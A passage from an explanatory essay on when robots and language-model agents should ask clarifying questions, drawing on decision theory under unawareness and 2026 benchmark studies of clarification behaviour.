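| Ask | **4** | 10 | 22 | 2.2 | – |
| Be shown | 6 | **6** | 15 | 5.1 | – |
| Continue cautiously | 7 | 7 | 43 | 3.4 | **7** |
| Stop | 8 | 8 | **8** | 8 | 8 |

Asking is the best response in the original case, but a single change can make any of the other responses best. Still, the robot doesn't need exact figures. If the other numbers stay the same, asking is best whenever the probability multiplied by the harm is between 2.5 and 30. For a harm of 100, that covers any probability from 2.5% to 30%.

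In the original case, the robot should ask, because the owner's answer is worth 5 and asking costs 2. Without her answer, the robot's best option is caution, which costs 7. If it asks, there is an 8% chance that she names the problem and the robot avoids it. If she names nothing, the chance that something is missing falls to about 2%, and the robot should carry on as planned. Excluding the cost of asking, the robot's average cost after hearing her answer is 2, which is 5 less than the cost of caution.

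Considering only one delivery understates the value of teaching the robot. Suppose the missing concept matters either on every delivery or on none, and the robot never gets a second lesson. Over ten deliveries, asking once costs 2 + 10 × 2 = 22, while one demonstration costs 5 + 10 × 1 = 15 and caution costs 70. From the fourth delivery on, the demonstration has a lower total cost than the question, because its more reliable lesson reduces the cost of every delivery.

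### Why the robot may see no value in asking

Someone inventing an example can choose the figures 10% and 100, but a robot that lacks the concept has no such figures and can't list the answers its owner might give.

The coffee robot can only represent answers about length and tilt. None of them would change its route, so it calculates that the value of asking is exactly zero. Like the robot in the off-switch game that was certain its action was good, it has no reason to ask, even if asking has no downside.

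An unexplained push from the owner makes a missing concept more likely, which helps in estimating one of the missing figures. It helps very little in estimating the other, the size of the harm. The owner might push equally hard to protect a laptop, where the harm could be 1,000, or a clean tablecloth, where it could be 10.

*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis) shows that information can have negative value for someone who is unaware of relevant possibilities, because she may misinterpret what she learns. The standard theory's result that a free answer can't make someone worse off on average, since she can always ignore it, doesn't hold in her case. The robot that watched a hundred detours and concluded that its owner didn't mind long paths would have done better if it hadn't seen them.

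### Allowing for something nobody has thought of

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely. In their 2021 book *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson ask how anyone can plan for possibilities they haven't thought of. In one example, a conservationist in 1920s Australia is deciding whether to release a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth might not eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that it might eat native plants instead.

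A person can't predict which possibility she will discover later, but she may be able to predict that she will discover one, because people learn which situations tend to surprise them. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this expectation is enough to plan with. A robot could likewise treat its feature list as more likely to be incomplete in a new home than in one where it has worked for years.

*Beyond Uncertainty*, by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, proposes adding a catch-all to the decision, according to a review by Elmitt (2023). The decision-maker lists every event she can think of and adds one more, marked "??", for the contingencies she suspects she is missing. If certain basic conditions hold, she can then choose by expected utility as usual. A robot without this entry is in effect certain that its list is complete, so it should be willing to bet anything on it.

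In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2014) work out the mathematics of a similar idea. They add an outcome that means "none of the above" and give it a probability and a value. In their example, someone is choosing between two sea routes from Spain to India. The familiar route, around the Cape of Good Hope, ends in either safe arrival or shipwreck. The untried route, to the west, might end in something else.

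Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe arrival is worth 100 and shipwreck 0. The familiar route around the Cape is safe 80% of the time, so it is worth 80. The western route has a 60% chance of safe arrival, a 10% chance of shipwreck and a 30% chance of something unimagined, so it is worth 60 + 0.3 × the value of the unknown. A fearful captain who values the unknown at 20 rates the western route at 66 and goes around the Cape. A captain who finds the unknown exciting and values it at 90 rates the western route at 87 and sails west.

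This includes the unknown in the calculation, but a robot's designers would still have to choose its probability and value. Karni and Vierø prove that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can infer from them the probability and value that person assigns to the unknown. They don't prove what those numbers should be. The designers could perhaps estimate the probability by checking how often similar robots had turned out to be missing something. The harm is harder to estimate, because the catch-all covers everything from a crooked napkin to a house fire.

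Discovering what was missing can also change older beliefs. Karni and Vierø's theory includes a rule called Reverse Bayesianism, which says that a discovery doesn't change the relative odds of the possibilities a person already had in mind. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule because a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. For example, first hearing of special relativity gave physicists reason to reconsider claims they had already thought about.

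Once the coffee robot learns about laptops from its owner's answer, it should give up its belief that she doesn't mind long paths, since the laptop explains her detours. Her answer may therefore be worth more than preventing a spill, because it also corrects a mistake that affects every other delivery.

In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) distinguishes between the gain from thinking of a possibility and the gain from knowing whether it is true. His example has two equally likely states of the world, which could be a dry year and a wet year for a farmer. A crop suited to only one kind of weather earns 2 in that weather and nothing in the other. A farmer who has never thought of wet years plants for dry ones and earns 1 on average, while one with a perfect forecast earns 2.

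A farmer who is aware of both kinds of weather but has no forecast earns something in between. If a crop exists that earns 2 in any weather, awareness alone is worth 1 and the forecast is worth nothing. If the best she can do is split her field and earn 1 either way, awareness is worth nothing until she gets a forecast. Quiggin proves that the values of awareness and the forecast add up to the same total as long as the most she could earn in each kind of weather stays the same.

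A short detour takes little extra time and works whether or not there is a laptop on the desk. So the robot gains a lot from learning that laptops matter, and much less from asking each morning whether one is there.

### Calculating when a language model should ask

Two methods from 2026 use these ideas to decide when a language model should ask about an unclear request. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, calculate the value of information directly. In their test on ambiguous questions, the model did the following at each turn:

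1. It wrote five possible readings of the request and scored how well each fitted the conversation.
2. It wrote five questions it could ask, and for each one simulated the reply of a user who had each reading in mind.
3. It estimated how good its final answer would be after each reply, and averaged the results.
4. It subtracted a cost for long messages, then asked the best question if that beat answering immediately.

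The researchers compared this with a version that tries only to reduce uncertainty about what the user means. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, with correctness on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average number of questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Value of information, short messages | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Value of information, long messages | 5.6 | 0.553 |
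| Uncertainty reduction, long messages | 9.1 | 0.536 |

The first two questions brought most of the improvement, and the next three or four added little. Choosing questions to reduce uncertainty took many more questions and gave slightly worse answers, because it makes a model ask about things that don't affect the result. Suppose the coffee robot assigns a 50% chance to its owner preferring the cup's handle on the left rather than the right, and a 10% chance to there being a laptop on her desk. Asking about the handle removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while asking about the laptop removes only 0.47 bits, so a robot that chooses questions only to reduce uncertainty will ask about the handle.

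In a second test, a simulated household robot cooked for people with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56–59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model that the test's designers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

Asking is worth less if the user can easily correct a mistake. When the researchers allowed corrections in the first test, the average number of questions in the version with long messages fell from 5.6 to 2.6. There were also 1.3 corrections on average, and the answers were about as good. This makes sense for a question about a film, where a wrong answer wastes a few seconds, but correcting a robot after it has wet a laptop doesn't undo the damage.

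Asking is also worth less if one response can cover every reading. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. These answers benefited from scoring that didn't penalise length, but the result fits Quiggin's argument.

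Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger one that handles customer-service tasks. Its reward for a question is

reward = average log-probability of each word in the user's true goal after the reply − the same average before the question

If the model gave those words a typical probability of 20% before the question and 30% after the reply, the reward is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. Staying silent earns 0, and a question that makes the goal harder to predict earns a negative reward. During training, the simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, so the model couldn't earn much by asking vague ones.

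Deng and colleagues tried the trained model with five agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task and only 0.3 extra steps overall. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the trained model's gain came from a set of just 50 airline tasks, so the gain amounts to two or three more successes per agent. In a separate test, success rose from about 15% to over 21% as the limit on questions increased, then levelled off or fell.

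Both methods seem good at choosing among things a model can already represent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model calculates the value of a question from five readings it wrote itself, and the simulated replies come from the same five. If the user means something else, that reading adds nothing to the calculated value of asking, so the model may never ask. If it does ask, the user could mention the missing reading, and the model could add it to its next list.

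Deng and colleagues' reward uses the true goal, even if the model would never have thought of it. But someone has to write that goal down for training, and afterwards the model can ask only the kinds of questions it has learned to produce. The tasks involved retail orders and airline bookings, which are familiar to any language model, and neither paper tests what happens when the model lacks the concept a person intends.

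An obvious extension, which neither paper tries, is to add "something I have not thought of" to the five readings. The model couldn't simulate a reply from a user with that reading, but it could estimate the value of an open question from experience. If robots had asked "Why did you push me?" 200 times and 30 of the answers had led to a useful new feature, the model could estimate that asking helps about 15% of the time.

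### What questions cost people

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measure the burden of a question by the number of words a user reads and writes. But their users were simulated, and real people care about more than word counts. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, asked 24 people to teach the robot Simon four concepts using coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of any square. Simon asked for particular arrangements of shapes so that the teacher could say whether they fitted the concept. In different sessions, it asked nothing, asked after every example, decided for itself when to ask, or waited for the teacher to invite a question.

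Simon's questions helped people teach it the concept. When it asked nothing, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate how much it had learned. People generally found teaching easiest when Simon asked after every example, and one said it was easy "because I didn't have to think". But they felt significantly less in control, and some complained of being bombarded with questions.

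Two thirds of participants preferred a robot that waited for an invitation to ask questions over one that decided when to ask. Waiting is a problem for a robot that lacks a concept, because its owner may not realise it has a question. Some of Simon's teachers forgot to invite questions. A signal such as a small light could show the owner that the robot has a question without forcing her to answer immediately.

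People also ignored some of Simon's questions, as the researchers had told them they could. When Simon decided for itself when to ask, most of the questions they ignored would have taught it nothing. Cakmak and colleagues suspect that pointless questions also made people less willing to answer useful ones. In the invented case, if the owner ignored half of the robot's questions, asking would work only 40% of the time. The total cost of asking would rise from 4 to 8, more than the cost of caution.

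People also misidentify features. Suppose a wrong answer makes the coffee robot take needless detours that cost 20. Asking then costs less than a demonstration only if the owner is wrong less than 10% of the time, assuming demonstrations never mislead the robot.

Simon's teachers had come to the laboratory to teach, so the study doesn't show how disruptive a question is to someone who is busy. If the coffee robot's owner is on the phone, the cost of a question might be more than 5 instead of 2, and caution would then be better than asking. The robot could carry this cup slowly and ask her after the call, in time for the next delivery.

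## Whether language models ask when they do not understand

Language models often answer straight away, even when they can detect that a request has several meanings. Asking a question in a chat window would barely interrupt the user, who is already reading the model's replies, whereas a robot that questions its owner during a phone call interrupts her.

### Noticing without asking

Su and Cardie tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real search queries. Human annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous. The researchers asked each model whether a question was ambiguous, and in a separate test just asked it the question.

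Most models recognised around 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when simply given a question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

The models may be worse at noticing ambiguity than the first figure suggests, because most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. A model that answers "ambiguous" whenever somebody raises the possibility would get all 575 ambiguous questions right without understanding any of them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. Still, a model that labels most questions ambiguous has more reason to ask for clarification, and these models almost never did.

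The models also differed from people in how they explained ambiguity. People often said that a question's scope was unclear. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be asking for a continent, a front or a single battle. The models gave that explanation much less often, and too often attributed the ambiguity to two people or things sharing a name. So even when a model does ask for clarification, it could ask about the wrong thing.

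Many assistants look up relevant passages before they answer. When Su and Cardie gave models passages from Wikipedia, the models asked for clarification even less often, though their average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The passages mostly made the models more likely to call a question clear, and didn't help them recognise ambiguous ones. For example, a passage about the 2016 *Jungle Book* film names the actor who voiced the snake, but it doesn't show that the user meant that film.

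All ten models are old now, and some newer ones ask much more often. But the gap between noticing and asking plausibly comes from how developers train models, and newer models may be trained the same way.

### Why training favours an immediate answer

In preference training, people compare several replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they choose. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models not to ask clarifying questions. The people judging see only the next reply, so a complete answer looks more helpful than a question the user hasn't answered yet.

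Zhang and colleagues therefore delay the judgement until the user has replied to any clarifying question and the model has answered. Suppose three people ask who won the football last night, and two of them mean American football. If they judge the replies immediately, an answer about American football wins by two votes to one. If the model instead asks which sport they mean, all three get the right answer, so asking is rated above answering immediately, which satisfied only two. In a tie, the direct answer wins because it saves the user's time.

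The researchers used simulated users and three small, now outdated models. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of valid answers it found.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after learning from example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with extra training on ratings of the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
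| Always asks, with extra training on whether the final answer was right | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rating the question alone helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models, while judging it by the final answer helped all three. This supports the explanation, though the comparison used only one rating model. Asking also raised scores on questions with a single answer, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. GPT-4 played the user and was given the expected answer, so its replies may have contained hints, although the researchers removed any that stated the answer.

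A model that always asks would soon annoy people. Other versions, trained to choose when to ask, did so about 56–61% of the time and scored between 24.3 and 29.1. Their choices weren't very good. The Llama 2 version's decisions matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a version that asked equally often but at random. The Llama 2 version was somewhat better at identifying when its direct answer would be right.

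Researchers have more recently tried to train models to make that choice better. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents (models that can take actions such as editing files) on coding and database tasks with essential information missing. When given all the information, the agents solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but they solved only 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask a person. The researchers then trained a medium-sized model with a reward for asking about the real gaps without asking too much else, and it became better at judging when to ask for help. This judgement therefore seems to be trainable, at least for gaps like those in training.

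Such training needs examples of requests that call for a question, and people are expensive to hire as judges. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use disagreement between models instead. They give the same request to several models, group the answers by meaning and calculate

entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group × log of that share)

If five models agree, the entropy is 0. If four agree and one doesn't, it is 0.50 with natural logarithms. An entropy of 0.45 or more counts in favour of asking. Another model separately judges whether the request leaves out something essential, and a further model resolves any conflict between the two signals. The system chooses what to ask by simulating a user's reply to each candidate question and keeping the question that reduces the entropy most. Yang and colleagues then train a single model on the results, so only preparing the training data requires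 several models.

This method can miss a gap that all the models share. If none of them has the concept the user intends, they may all produce the same wrong reading, and the entropy will be zero. The separate judge could still flag the error, but it is also a language model and may well have the same gap.

Training on task success rewards lucky guesses. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents see images from a user's point of view and choose items for that user on websites. The researchers reviewed 78 successful runs by four models on tasks meant to call for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent guessed correctly while at least one other item still fitted everything it had seen and heard. Only three of the 78 runs included an answer that told the agent which item was right.

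### Counting the answers a model can give

Tang and colleagues let a model's own knowledge decide whether it should ask. Their method, CircleClar, estimates how many different answers the model can reliably give to a question. For the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book*, it works like this:

1. The model lists every answer that might be right, and repeats this until it has made six lists. The lists might include Scarlett Johansson, Sterling Holloway and, by mistake, Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in 2016.
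2. For each name, the model writes a more specific question that should have that name as its answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?"
3. It answers each new question ten times.
4. A name stays on the list if it is the most common answer to its own question and comes up at least six times.

Bill Murray would probably drop out, because no sensible question about the snake leads back to him. If no names remain, the model abstains. If one remains, it answers, and if two or more remain, it asks the user which one they meant.

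To test the lists, the researchers worked out which valid answers each model could give reliably once the question was fully specified. CircleClar recovered these sets of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On 100 carefully checked questions, it scored 74.1 out of 100 with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 63.9 for an older method. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the older method scored 77.9, CircleClar scored 68.9, and asking the model for one list scored 68.5. The check works mostly by removing wrong answers, and stronger models list fewer of them.

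CircleClar also chose between answering, asking and abstaining better than the alternatives in most settings. One alternative, explaining the counting rule to the model and letting it decide directly, was no more reliable than a general instruction to ask when the question was ambiguous. A model can correctly decide to ask because it has two names on its list, even if one of them is wrong. The researchers therefore also compared the methods that list answers on a stricter test, which required the answers behind each decision to be right. CircleClar was generally the best of these methods on the 100 carefully checked questions, but results on the larger AmbigQA set were more mixed.

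The rule can fail when a model lacks the concept the user intends. A model with information about only the 2016 film produces one name, so under CircleClar it should answer, and the researchers score this as correct. A user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name without a warning. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count also leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer, although the model could still usefully ask about those.

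### Asking about goals the user left out

Sometimes the wording of a request is clear but the user wants more than it says. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to charge her credit card at the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account, leaving her with overdraft fees.

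The researchers created 500 planning puzzles with hidden goals of this kind, using five standard types of problem. Each model saw the person's stated goals and a plan the person expected the robot to follow. The plan was based on false beliefs about the starting situation, but it contained clues to the hidden goals. If it included calibrating a camera, for instance, the person might want a photograph. The model had to name all the person's goals, including the unstated ones.

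No model asked a question when the researchers simply told it to name the goals. This is weak evidence that the models were reluctant to ask, because the prompt called for an answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and another language model that knew the goals replied. The table shows how often two of the models named every goal without adding any, with the same final instruction in both experiments:

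| Type of puzzle | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, with questions | Qwen 3.5, no questions | Qwen 3.5, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring with rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Operating satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped both models with the block puzzles, but Qwen did worse on the other four types when it asked. After asking, the models more often added goals that the person didn't have, and Qwen did this in 36% of its answers, up from 11% without questions. These errors were partly due to the simulated person, which sometimes gave false information. At other times it listed the goals outright, so the model had nothing to work out. The models failed to finish some puzzles, including more than a third of those about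 rovers, so the comparisons aren't exact.

The person and the robot described the world with the same set of facts, such as which block is on which. The models therefore had every concept they needed to write down the hidden goals. The only thing they did not know was which of these facts the person wanted to be true.

### What agents do when details are missing

Guessing is riskier for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may act on the guess for an hour before anyone looks. How often agents ask questions varies widely between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of office work with unclear instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came after 43% of GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of Claude's, by which point an agent may have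 a good deal of work to redo.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 real sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and it could probably have asked about at least some of these things. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Claude also classified the data, which end in early 2026.

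Current models can ask useful questions when told to. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Models had to question a simulated client before they started and then build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best after asking, completing 67%. Models still misunderstood some requirements that the client had fully explained. When the researchers questioned them about these requirements, they got 2.8–6.4% wrong, depending on the model.

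Agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 web tasks and had simulated users, such as retired people and managers with a deadline, request them in their own words. Average task completion across nine models fell from 69% to 44%. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. Neither requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile restored its original completion rate.

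Some of the apparent failures were good behaviour. In about 11% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to. One user asked an agent to confirm a fixed price before it sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending, and the user gave it five out of five, but the automatic check counted the task as failed. Training an agent on that check would teach it not to stop when the user wants it to.

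Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as models asked more, partly because the replies added irrelevant material. *CONTRA* (2026) considers only questions whose answers would change what the program does. This resembles choosing questions by value of information. It selected questions better than the other methods tested with all four coding agents, including one built on GPT-5.5.

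*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the coffee robot. It made the goal, context or constraints of 48 computer tasks unclear, either through ambiguous wording or by leaving information out. A constraint might forbid the agent to open certain files. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory).

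When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, in some cases because they stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear, they finished almost as many tasks as with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected all the constraints fell by 73 points. They completed the job but did something the user didn't want, like the robot that takes the shortest level path over a laptop.

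Huang and colleagues also estimated what the agents' questions could have achieved. For each run in which an agent asked something, they substituted that agent's average result under full instructions. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the broken constraints. An unstated constraint doesn't block an agent's work the way an unclear goal does, so the agent has less reason to stop. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, which suggests that developers could change how often agents ask without training a new model.

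### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, says to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues or making choices that are easy to reverse. It should take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the time.

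OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version, from May 2024, told models to ask rather than guess if a user's request was notably unclear, but by default not to ask when no user was there to reply. Versions from 2025 give models more room to answer based on a plausible interpretation and state their assumptions. They also say models should consider the downsides of a wrong assumption as well as those of asking a question.

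Both developers rely on the model to detect that something is unclear, which is hard when it lacks the concept involved. Stating assumptions may still help. The coffee robot could never say "I assume you don't mind coffee over your laptop", but it could say "I'm taking the shortest level path", and its owner might see the problem. Pausing before destructive actions wouldn't help, because the robot can't recognise carrying the cup as destructive.

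### Testing for a missing concept

These studies test whether models ask about missing details, and the models usually have the concepts they need. A coding agent may not have been told which cancellations qualify for a refund, but it has the concept of a refund. In many of the studies, a language model also plays the user, as GPT-5.6 Terra did for all 44 users in *PersonaCUABench*. Requests written by a language model are unlikely to involve a concept that language models lack.

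Low asking rates in these tests are still a bad sign, because a model that doesn't ask when it can see two readings probably won't ask about a distinction it has never considered. High asking rates are less reassuring, because the model may ask only when it can already list the alternatives. A missing concept could be easier to notice than ordinary ambiguity, though, when the person uses an unfamiliar word for it, as with the robot that asked what "rattling" meant. A robot doesn't get that clue when a person pushes its arm.

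A direct test would need a concept that the model doesn't have, so researchers could invent one. Suppose a potter uses an assistant to pack her orders. She calls a pot "tessy" if its age in days since leaving the kiln is less than its wall thickness in millimetres, and she wants tessy pots packed upright. A pot with a 6 mm wall is tessy until it is six days old. The assistant's records include each pot's age, thickness, colour and price, so it could build the concept, but it has no reason to have done so already.

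The researchers would first show the model 20 of her past packing decisions and ask it to predict 50 more. If it did much better than someone who always gave the more common answer, the concept would be too easy to guess. Another copy of the model would receive the rule in words and would have to do well, to make sure that the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. The model would then get one of four requests:

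| Request | What the model lacks |
|---|---|
| "Pack pots less than five days old upright" | Nothing |
| "Pack the new ones upright" | Which of two familiar meanings she intends: new designs or newly fired pots |
| "Pack the tessy ones upright" | The meaning of an obviously new word |
| "Pack these orders", after which she turns some of the pots upright | A concept that nothing in the request mentions |

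The fourth request is the coffee case. For each request, the researchers would record whether the model asked anything, whether its question was open or offered only choices such as colour and price, and how many of 50 new pots it packed correctly after the reply. The first request would identify models that ask about everything. Either a person or a program with fixed replies should play the potter, so that the answers reveal no more than the model asked for.

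A harder version would leave thickness out of the records. The model could then ask a good question, get a full explanation and still be unable to tell which pots were tessy. It would have to ask for the measurements or leave the packing to her.

The results would show developers what to work on. A model might ask about "new" and "tessy" but go on packing while the potter silently corrects it. That model can spot unclear wording but not a missing concept, and it would need something like the robot's situational confidence. For instance, it could track how well the records explain her corrections and ask an open question if they explain almost none. Another model might ask at the right moment and still pack the next 50 pots badly, in which case training it to ask more often would only waste the potter's time.
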